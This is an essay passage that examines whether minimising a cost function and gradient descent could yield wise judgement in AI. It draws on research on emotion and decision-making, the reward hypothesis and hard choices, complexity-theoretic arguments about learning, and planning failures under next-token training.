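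Shakeri regards this remark as a striking technical description of Care, but thinks that a learned number can only imitate what emotion does. Sutskever is less pessimistic, and says that training on text might supply whatever the patient lacked, though he isn't sure. He also tells Patel that anything an AI system can do with a value function, it can do without one, only more slowly. If emotion works the same way, it is an efficient way to reach good decisions but might not be the only one.

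The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied such patients, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower front of the brain. According to *Response to Hypothetical Social Scenarios in Individuals with Traumatic Brain Injury*, the patients' intellectual abilities were generally well preserved, but they might feel no embarrassment where other people would, and their decisions repeatedly turned out badly. Damasio proposed that people learn to associate situations with bodily feelings, which then steer them away from options that have hurt them before.

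A card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, tests this idea. Players choose from four decks without knowing what is in them.

| Decks | Win on each card | Losses over ten cards | Result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | 100 | 1,250 | −250 |
| Two good decks | 50 | 250 | +250 |

Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, report that healthy players usually move towards the good decks, whereas the patients kept choosing the bad ones. Experimenters also measured tiny changes in sweating and found that the patients reacted after wins and losses but didn't develop the reaction that normally comes before a risky choice.

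The evidence for this is mixed. Players often know more about the decks than their choices reveal, so feelings may not guide those choices. In 13 of 17 studies that Latibeaudiere and colleagues mention, participants chose one of the bad decks as often as one of the good ones. This bad deck produces a loss on only one card in ten, which may be why people like it.

Even if Damasio is right, his patients don't fit Shakeri's view well. They were as mortal as anyone else, and Sutskever's patient had savings to lose. They even reacted to their losses, but they seem to have lacked a signal that made past losses affect their next choice. A simple program could have such a signal if it kept a running average for each deck. After enough cards, the averages would show a loss of about 25 a card for the bad decks and a gain of about 25 for the good ones. So the patients support the view that good judgement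 needs something to serve the function of emotion, but they also show that being able to die isn't enough.

### Bodies that maintain themselves

Biologists and neuroscientists have their own version of the argument. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth describes living things as having "skin in the game", because they constantly work to stay alive. A cell rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, unlike a car factory, which only makes cars.

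Seth uses this mainly to argue about consciousness, and he requires less for intelligence because intelligence is about what a system does. He agrees with Searle about simulated storms, but thinks that a computer that simulates chess-playing well enough is playing chess. He allows that some forms of intelligence may depend on living tissue and that simulation may never reproduce them. Judgement could be one of these, but Seth doesn't say it is. Daphne's decision to consult her junior colleague seems more like playing chess than like a storm, in that a computer that simulated the decision well enough would be making it.

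In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the philosopher Johannes Kleiner replies to Seth that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build a machine that had them.

### A network with needs

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask, "whose goals?" They think an intelligent machine should have the goal of preserving itself, as organisms do by keeping their temperature, blood sugar and so on within safe limits. A machine that had to do this might come to care about what it does.

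*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a simple version that uses a neural network to read handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the network's learning rate, which is the step size in the one-weight model, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals the network can accept or reject a digit's effect. It decides by simulating both options and checking which version of itself would do better on the images it has just seen.

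The researchers then kept changing the rules, for example by swapping the labels "zero" and "nine". When they made no swaps, the network was slightly less accurate than one with a fixed learning rate. When they swapped two labels every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network with a need continued to learn. Man and colleagues didn't compare it with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, so the benefit may come from the adjustable rate rather than the need.

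The network's need is also rather weak. The network can't die, and its measure of its own condition is its accuracy at reading digits, which its designers wanted from it anyway. In the published outline of the program, accepting a misread digit has the effect the network predicted, not the effect of the real digit, so the network can't poison itself by mistake. Someone who shares Shakeri's view would call this a simulation of need, and here that seems right.

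Man and colleagues describe the network's well-being as a target for it to optimise. If they are right, having something at stake is a way of minimising a cost tied to the system's own condition. They also see the danger in building robots that want to survive, and suggest giving the robots more feelings so that they can understand other beings' interests as well as their own.

### Willa on her deathbed

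Suppose Willa has a month to live and doesn't mind dying, and her children are fighting over money. She can still tell them why they should compromise, and her advice may be better because she no longer wants any of the money. Her children's relationship is at stake for her. So wise judgement can't require concern for one's own survival.

Heidegger's view can allow for this, because Willa knows that her time is short even if she isn't afraid. But if a new drug then made her immortal, her children could still ruin their relationship, and it is hard to believe that she would no longer be able to advise them. This isn't a problem for Haugeland's view, because it never made survival the stake.

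*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) defines care in a way that covers Willa. It uses "stress" for the gap between how things are and how they would best be for an agent. Care is concern for relieving stress, whatever the agent is made of. A bacterium cares about the sugar near it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, but people can care about what happens after they die. An agent can also care about other beings, by treating their stress as a reason to act. The paper's model for this is the Bodhisattva, who in Buddhist tradition vows to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient beings.

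This makes caring a functional role, which a functionalist would expect a machine to be able to fill. Even a thermostat meets the definition, since it works to close the gap between the room's temperature and its setting. A more demanding role would include what caring does for Willa, which is to direct her attention to what matters and keep her from giving up when her children won't listen. An essay in Communications of the ACM adds that people show care by taking stands and sustaining them over a long time. A chatbot that forgets each conversation would do badly by that standard, but a system with a lasting memory might not.

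### Whether the missing thing is sapience or sentience

Shakeri argues that a decision with irreversible consequences requires a being who can suffer if the decision is wrong. Suffering is part of sentience. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out an irony in such arguments. Philosophers used to deny that animals had minds because animals couldn't do things like mathematics, and now many deny that machines have minds because machines lack the emotions and senses that people share with animals.

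If Simonelli is right that sapience doesn't require sentience, Shakeri needs to show that a system without feelings would judge worse. Feelings may change what a thinker notices and chooses, as Damasio believes, but something else might have the same effects, and researchers could look for those effects in a machine's decisions. If feelings make no such difference, a machine without them would lack sentience but could still judge as well as a person does.

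Joseph Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, so caring isn't something added to an understanding that a machine might already have. This may well be true of people. Willa's understanding of her children's quarrel would change if she stopped loving them. But a very different kind of system might still understand the quarrel in another way. Dreyfus thought, for similar reasons, that machines couldn't tell which facts were relevant, but they later learned to do it.

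Haugeland's deeper kind of responsibility is a better test than suffering, because it concerns what a thinker does when its theory fails. A scientist who gives up her life's work because the evidence contradicts it is sapient in a way that something better at calculating need not be. A machine trained only to defend its first answer would fail this test, but one trained on problems where the first answer is often wrong might learn to pass it, whether or not it felt anything about being wrong.

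## Whether everything that matters can be scored by one number

A scientist deciding whether to abandon her theory has to weigh the evidence against years of work and her colleagues' jobs. To train a machine to make such decisions by minimising a cost function, someone must combine all of these considerations into one number. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis implies that this is always possible, since it holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. Computer scientists have since proved which goals fit the hypothesis, and some that don't fit look sensible.

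### From a ranking to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of the agent's possible histories. Actions have uncertain results, so the ranking must also cover gambles between histories. Four of the conditions for turning such a ranking into numbers come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s:

- completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent
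- transitivity: someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate
- independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate
- continuity: if the banana comes between the other two, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain

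Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets all four conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Continuity lets us work out the utilities from the ranking, so they contain no information beyond it. For example, if an apple has utility 1 and chocolate has utility 0, and a banana is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of an apple with chocolate otherwise, then the banana has utility 0.7.

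A utility for a whole history isn't yet a reward, which arrives step by step. With only these four conditions, the reward for a step might depend on everything that had happened before it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, for rewards that depend only on the latest step. An event may add a fixed amount to the value of whatever follows, and may shrink the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, but it can't reverse which future is better:

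u(event, then future) = r + γ × u(future)

Here r is the reward for the event and γ is a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose one evening is worth 5 and another 3. If a morning with r = 1 and γ = 0.9 comes before each, the two days are worth 5.5 and 3.7, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.8.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking fits a reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions, so the reward hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others. They have also published a formal version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People often violate the conditions in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can pursue a coherent goal badly. To challenge the hypothesis as it applies to sapience, a critic needs a goal that a wise person might have and that violates at least one of the conditions.

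### A risk that someone refuses at any odds

Suppose a town council can approve a factory that will probably bring a modest gain but might cause a catastrophe. Let the gain be worth 1, the status quo 0 and the catastrophe −999,999. If the risk of catastrophe is p, the factory's expected value is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−999,999) = 1 − 1,000,000p

Suppose a new factory adds 1 to a town's score and a catastrophe there would subtract one million. The factory's expected score is above zero when the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million. It is −9 at a risk of one in 100,000 and 0.9 at one in ten million. A councillor who would refuse the factory at any risk above zero violates continuity, which requires her to accept it if the risk is small enough. No finite scores can represent her preferences, because a larger penalty for the catastrophe only lowers the risk at which the factory becomes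 acceptable. If the catastrophe scored minus infinity, every plan that risked it would also score minus infinity, so the scores could not show that she prefers a risk of one in a billion to a risk of one in two.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that, without the continuity assumption, options are ranked by several numbers in strict order of priority, as a dictionary compares first letters before second ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out the case of a single infinitely bad outcome, which needs two numbers, first the probability of avoiding that outcome and then ordinary reward. In the paper's illustration, an agent takes the safer of two paths however much reward it gives up, and considers reward only when both are equally safe.

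Comparing plans by risk first, and by a second number only when the risks are equal, could be a good rule for a machine with one critical safety requirement, but it is a poor model of a wise person. Two real plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the second number would hardly ever matter. A father who applied this rule to the risk of his daughter's death could never drive her to the beach if she would be slightly safer at home. When people say they would never risk a child's life, they usually mean a risk above some level, and a single number can express that.

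### Two rooms and two shelves

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes goals that no step-by-step reward can express. The following example reverses one from the paper. A robot alternates daily between a kitchen and a workshop, whatever it does. Each day it puts its tools on the left shelf or the right one. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both rooms.

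Suppose the reward depends only on the room and the shelf. In the kitchen the robot gets K₁ for the left shelf and K₂ for the right, and in the workshop it gets W₁ for the left and W₂ for the right. The last column uses the values 3, 1, 2 and 0.

| Kitchen | Workshop | Reward over two days | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | K₁ + W₁ | 5 |
| Right | Right | K₂ + W₂ | 1 |
| Left | Right | K₁ + W₂ | 3 |
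| Right | Left | K₂ + W₁ | 3 |

The scores of the two matching policies add up to K₁ + K₂ + W₁ + W₂, and so do the scores of the two mismatched ones. In the example, both totals are 6. If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatched ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of rewards can make this happen. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies every kitchen reward by one constant and every workshop reward by another, so the two totals stay equal.

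We can fix this by letting the robot remember which side it used yesterday and giving it 1 for using the same side today and 0 otherwise. From the second day on, both matching policies earn 1 a day and both mismatched ones earn nothing. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth condition, because which action is better today depends on which side the robot used yesterday.

Such goals aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random goals, each a set of acceptable policies, for small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the goals had no matching reward. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists.

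Caution about risk causes a similar problem. Someone may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The same gamble may become worth taking once she has savings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the usual formulas for caution can't be built into step-by-step rewards. For example, a cautious person might value a total of 8 at its square root, about 2.8. If the 8 arrives as two payments of 4, adding the square root of each payment gives 4 instead.

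Much wise conduct depends on the past in this way. Giving a neighbour £20 is generous if she needs it, but merely honest if she lent it to you last week. A reward that covers promises, debts and apologies therefore has to take account of past events. People manage this by remembering a summary, such as the fact that they owe £20. Keeping track of every possible history would be impractical, since even if only one of two things could happen each day, there would be over a billion possible histories after 30 days. Choosing what to remember is a practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that one number is too few.

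### Several goals at once

Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that adding up weighted objectives rules out some compromises. Suppose Willa can settle her two children's quarrel over money in three ways. She can let the first child have 10 and the second nothing, do the reverse, or pay for a compromise that leaves each with 4. With equal weights, the totals are 10, 10 and 8. If she gives one child more weight, the plan that gives that child 10 beats the compromise by more. So no positive weights favour the compromise, although it is the best option if she wants the worse-off child to do as well as possible.

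Skalse and Abate prove that a single step-by-step reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from a few degenerate cases, this excludes rules that set strict priorities, impose minimum standards or help the worst-off.

But Willa could score each plan by the smaller share, which gives 0, 0 and 4. Each score is one number, even though it isn't a weighted sum. If the money arrived monthly, she would also need to track what each child had received so far. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest that an agent could learn by following the gradient of a smooth function of several expected rewards. So their theorem restricts one common kind of cost function but doesn't rule out others.

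They also note that if a task is one fixed way of behaving, some reward always makes that behaviour the best policy. Such a reward can be as empty as the bottle cap's objective, because the designer must already know the right behaviour. It also helps little in training. Training seldom finds the best policy, so a useful score must also rank the imperfect ones sensibly.

Fairness can also conflict with independence. Suppose Willa has one ring to give away, and it would be equally good for either of two children to have it. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the ring to the elder, but Willa may well prefer to toss, so that each child has a chance. A defender of the axioms can treat "won in a fair toss" and "given outright" as different outcomes. If defenders could redescribe outcomes without limit, no behaviour would count against the axioms, but this redescription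 is reasonable because the children would care about the difference anyway.

Some wise instructions concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. A careful person similarly keeps options open that she has no plans to use. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward captures such an instruction in every environment. A designer who knows a building can penalise a robot for going through its one-way doors, but a score that worked everywhere would have to depend on a model of the world that shows whether a way back exists.

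Vamplew and colleagues think separate scores would also help a machine detect situations it isn't prepared for. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system keeps the objectives separate, it can detect that it has no way to trade them off, which a single total could hide, and then ask a person or shut down safely.

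They also argue that animals have no single objective, since food matters more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. This argument is weaker, because a single score can depend on how hungry the animal is. They concede that evolution, which they describe as optimising for reproductive fitness alone, produced creatures with many internal rewards. An agent with many rewards might therefore arise from training on one, though they think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical.

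### Sorbet, pie and whipped cream

Anyone who can rank a finite list of options, ties included, can number them. But no numbering can represent a pair of options where neither is better and the two aren't equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that such pairs exist and that they make many important choices hard.

Her simplest example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, when all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both and find neither better. Then someone adds whipped cream to the pie, and you like it better than before, but still not better than the sorbet. This means the sorbet and the plain pie weren't equally good, because if both had scored, say, 7, the pie with cream would have scored above 7 and beaten the sorbet.

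Ruth Chang says the two desserts are "on a par", meaning that they differ in value but the difference doesn't favour either one. She distinguishes this from having no common unit of value, which need not make a choice hard. Nobody can say how many slices of pie a lifetime's achievement is worth, but the achievement is clearly better. *The Specification Trap* (2025) overlooks this distinction when it appeals to Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. It concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But options without a common unit can still be ranked, so the conclusion needs support from cases like the sorbet and the pie.

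The argument isn't conclusive. You might easily notice a small improvement in a pie but compare pie with sorbet much less accurately, and so miss a slight preference for one of them. Ruth Chang replies that you have authority over what tastes better to you, within a margin of error, but it is hard to say how wide that margin is. Her view is more persuasive about larger choices. Sartre's student had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, and he might not have known which was better even with precise forecasts of both lives.

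If she is right, such goals violate completeness, and the reward hypothesis fails for them. Developers could run into this problem when they train a reward model on people's comparisons. Suppose raters split evenly between sorbet and pie, and evenly between sorbet and pie with cream, but nearly all prefer pie with cream to plain pie. An even split means equal scores, so the first two results give all three desserts the same score, but the third requires a higher score for pie with cream than for plain pie. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she calls forcing a ranking on such options "a kind of value distortion".

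In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring people in to decide them. She thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option. She rejects tossing a coin, though she says it would be fine if the options were equal.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that today's agents could recognise hard choices, because they are optimisers. One policy for allocating donated livers combines two objectives into one score, medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. It settles every case, but somebody has to decide how large the penalty should be. Keeping the objectives separate doesn't let an agent recognise hard choices either, since the usual method discards an option only when another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Nobody finds it hard to choose between preventing the Holocaust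 and eating a piece of cake, but the method keeps both options because only the second involves cake.

Wang acknowledges that language models can say that a choice is hard. They can because the cost function that trains them ranks their answers, not the options the answers are about. For example, raters could give the highest score to a reply that says neither of two desserts is better and explains what each has to offer. Training on a complete ranking of answers can therefore produce a system that doesn't rank every pair of desserts.

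Wang also explores using an ensemble of models. For example, one model might score sorbet 8, plain pie 6 and pie with cream 6.5, while another scores them 6, 8 and 8.5. Both score pie with cream above plain pie, but sorbet is highest in the first model and lowest in the second, so the ensemble could flag the choice between sorbet and pie as hard. The difference might also come from ignorance, which more information could fix. Wang is more pessimistic about machines resolving hard choices, because people do so by deliberating until they form a preference, and a machine would have to modify its own objectives.

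### Problems that resist calculation

Johnson and colleagues go further than Ruth Chang by defining wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. They list seven ways a problem can be intractable. The examples of Willa, Daphne and Ron are theirs.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake don't fit on one scale | Willa weighs money against her children's relationship |
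| Transformative | The result may change what the person wants | A couple decide whether to have a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | Ron plans for an election |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start have large effects | A farmer wants next month's weather |
| Nonstationary | The process itself keeps changing | A student chooses a trade that technology may alter |
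| Out of distribution | The case is far from past experience | Daphne sees symptoms she doesn't understand |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer would take too long to calculate | A chess player looks for the perfect first move |

Only the first two kinds give reason to doubt the score itself. In the others, a good score may exist, but the agent can't work out which action will maximise it. This need not matter much for training. AlphaZero couldn't calculate every chess game to the end, but it still learned to play superbly from a reward for winning.

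This suggests a reply to Johnson and colleagues: minimising a cost function can train good habits for problems that nobody can optimise. Suppose blight ruins one crop each year, wheat as often as barley, and nobody can predict which. A farmer who plants only wheat harvests either 10 units or nothing. One who splits the field between the two crops harvests 5 every year, and a household needs 4. Training that scores farmers by how many years they last will favour those who split their fields, even if none of them works out the odds. Splitting the field also protects against an unfamiliar pest that attacks one crop, but not against a drought that kills both.

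A wise farmer would notice that drought had made the old habit useless. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this kind of metacognition is mostly an evolved feature of human brains, while people learn particular rules of thumb from experience and from one another. They doubt that a machine would learn it from experience alone. But evolution also selected this ability for its results, so its origin is no reason to think that selecting for good results can't produce it.

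The reply supports the claim that optimisation produced wisdom, but weakens the claim that being wise means optimising. A farmer who splits the field out of habit isn't minimising anything at that moment, and one who abandons the habit may not be either. If Johnson and colleagues are right that wisdom is for problems nobody can optimise, being wise can't consist in optimising them.

Johnson and colleagues grant that training a model by scoring its outputs may indirectly select sound strategies, but they object that the resulting model would often emulate a wise person's decisions without being wise. That would be true of a system that had only memorised what wise people do, but it is much less convincing about one that has learned to notice when its strategy is failing and look for another. One remedy they propose is to reward a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right.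 This reward is also a score, so their objection applies to what developers usually measure, not to training a model to minimise a cost.

Incommensurable and transformative problems are harder to train for, because someone has to judge how things turned out. A woman who values quiet evenings may be glad, after having a child, that she gave them up. A cost function must count her earlier preferences, her later ones or some mixture, and it isn't obvious which is right. A scorer could instead mark how she decided, for example whether she talked to parents and considered that she might change. Psychologists already score people's reflections on dilemmas in roughly this way. But a scorer can reward the wrong habit. Willa usually advises her children to compromise, and Johnson and colleagues say she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. A scorer who gave every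 compromise full marks would train a machine to recommend compromise even then.

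## Whether gradient descent can find a sapient system

Even if a cost function rewarded every wise decision and no foolish one, training would still have to find a system with a low cost. Gradient descent follows only the local slope of the cost, so it might never reach such a system, even if one exists. It might also reach a low cost with a system that works quite differently from a wise person.

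### What a large enough network can represent

The universal approximation theorems establish that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any margin of error above zero, there exists a large enough neural network that stays within that margin across the whole domain. For example, a network can approximate the squares of numbers between 0 and 1 using straight pieces that join points on the curve. A common kind of artificial neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line, so each extra neuron can add a bend to the network's output. Two straight pieces come within 0.0625 of the right answer everywhere, and ten come within 0.0025.

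The theorems apply only within the domain. Given the input 10, the ten-piece network would continue its last straight line and output 18.1 instead of 100. The theorems also don't provide a method for finding the weights. In this example, someone who already knew how to square numbers chose where the bends go.

Language models have a similar guarantee. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any distribution of texts, including one in which all the advice is wise. Critics reply that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan answer that such a model may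 have learned a good plan and slipped while carrying it out. If so, another program could catch the mistake and go back. They worry more that training might never produce an accurate predictor.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject universal approximation as an argument for machine intelligence. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model of ours can capture, and that intelligent behaviour takes place in "non-ergodic" environments, where, roughly, a long record of the past may not show the range of what can happen next. They are right that a theorem about one fixed function on a bounded domain can't show that a machine would cope with an open-ended world. But Willa has no such model of her children either, and she copes by listening to what they say and changing her advice. To show that artificial general intelligence is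 impossible, as they claim to, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could learn to cope in that way.

### A proof that learning to act like a person is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that a program that behaves like a person exists, and argue that nobody can feasibly find one by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample flawless records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia needs a reasonable chance of finding a program A, below some maximum size, that meets a very low standard:

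Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in s. If people might show 2 of 10 possible behaviours, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as the complexity of situations, n, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

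Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of n. If a task takes n² steps, situations of size 100 need 10,000 steps. If it takes 2ⁿ, they need about 10³⁰. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a source of examples with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some small, efficient program predicts every answer or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss.
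2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has proved that finding out which of these is true is intractable.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it on the examples several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists, and if it doesn't, none does. This would be a fast solution to an intractable problem, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

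They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look impressive but differs from people in an enormous number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the third step. That step applies Ingenia's method to arbitrary examples, but Ingenia only needed a method that works on human behaviour. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a collection of photographs, the same proof would show that learning to label them is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. The same reasoning would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is lighter or darker than a medium grey.

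Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern that a small program could produce. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies a related, older result from learning theory to general intelligence. If a learner has seen the answers to all but one of a list of yes-or-no questions, half of the patterns that fit those answers have "yes" as the missing answer and half have "no". Averaged over every pattern, all methods of guessing therefore do equally well. A learner can do better only if it favours some patterns over others, which researchers call inductive bias, and the world contains more of the patterns it favours. Some image networks, for example, look for the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs well. Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever find the right biases for learning human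 behaviour, but says nobody has proved that finding them is impossible.

People with pen and paper can follow almost any procedure, including ones that scramble their input beyond recognition, and someone might use this fact to try to repair the proof. Guerzhoy replies that such procedures may be much easier to learn if the data includes the written working. Some can't be learned without it. For example, no learner, human or machine, could predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and we don't consider people less intelligent for failing to.

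Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, which isn't the same as being wise. A system that copied human behaviour perfectly would also copy unwise behaviour, such as gambling away the house. A wise system might also settle a family quarrel in a way that no person would.

### The first step on a path

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task in which gradient descent fails to find a solution. A model receives a list of links between numbered points, in random order, along with a start and a goal. Several paths lead away from the start, and only one reaches the goal. Suppose the paths are 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→1, and the goal is 1. The model should write 3, 7, 1. The easy method is to begin at the goal and trace the links back to the start.

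Next-token training didn't produce that method in either of the two network designs they tried. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than if they had picked a path at random, so they were right about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. A model that guesses evenly between the two paths in the example has these costs:

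| Correct next point | Model's probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The later points are easy to predict because training shows the model the correct path so far, and after 3, only one link leads onward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. When they gave the models a wrong first point, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, although it didn't lead to the goal.

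Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first point still carries any information about planning. To get that point right, the model must trace every link back correctly, and a chain with one wrong operation is no more useful than a chain with five. If a network could try ten operations at each of five links, there would be 100,000 combinations. The cost would hardly fall until the network found the right one, so the slope gives almost no guidance. More examples don't help, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

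A small change to the objective can fix this. Models trained to write the path backwards learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the correct path during training and made the models predict all of it at once, which worked on some of the easier graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained models to predict one extra token ahead. On graphs with two paths of five points, these models reached 100% accuracy after half a million examples, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% with any amount of data. On a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead.

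Huang and colleagues also examined how a small network solved the task. Its first layer picked out the goal, and its second found the point that led to it. Ron, the political consultant, similarly works backwards from an imagined defeat. The extra prediction helped because it gave the first layer its own training signal, which the signals meant for the second layer didn't obscure.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that training a model to predict several tokens failed on a graph with five longer paths, while training it to predict the order of upcoming tokens succeeded. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that also learned to predict their own next internal state solved nearly every graph of every shape tested.

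A model that plans perfectly minimises all these objectives, including the next-token objective that failed. So training may not find wise behaviour even when that behaviour has the lowest cost. The failure is also weak evidence about training in general, since it disappears when the objective changes. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that even next-token training can teach tasks with many steps if the examples include the steps.

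A real language model can plan ahead too. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line of one couplet, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. It is unclear whether next-token prediction or later training produced this skill, but gradient descent produced it in either case.

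### A maze that rewards the wrong turn

Minimising a cost function can also lead a search into a dead end. To escape from a Chinese finger trap, you must first push your fingers further in, which seems like the wrong direction. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built a maze with the same difficulty. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot, keeping the networks that scored well and changing them at random. Their method differs from gradient descent, but both can get stuck when every small change makes the score worse.

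In one version, a network scored better the closer its robot finished to the goal. In another, it scored better the further its robot finished from where other robots had ended up. The novelty of a finishing point x was its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

For the maze, Lehman and Stanley scored each robot by averaging its squared distances from its neighbours. A robot with three neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away would score (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7. The score did not depend on the goal.

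| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not reported |

A later passage gives 4 runs, not 3, for the goal-seeking search in the hard maze, but the gap is large either way. Dead ends just short of the goal trapped that search, because a robot had to move away from the goal to get out, which lowered its score. The novelty search avoided this problem, but it struggled when the researchers removed the walls, because robots could then find endless new places outside the maze without learning anything about the way through it.

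Novelty is also a score, and Lehman and Stanley write that their method "explicitly maximizes novelty". The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding closeness to the goal, not against optimisation in general. It also suggests that an obvious score for wisdom might be bad to train on. A model that hedges every answer could look close to a humble one, and its score might fall when it first starts to say plainly what it knows.

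### Same answers, different workings

By 2023, researchers had partial answers about what training builds in small networks when it reaches a low cost. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in Othello, a game in which players trap lines of their opponent's discs and turn them over. They gave it only lists of moves, although which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board. They could still read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

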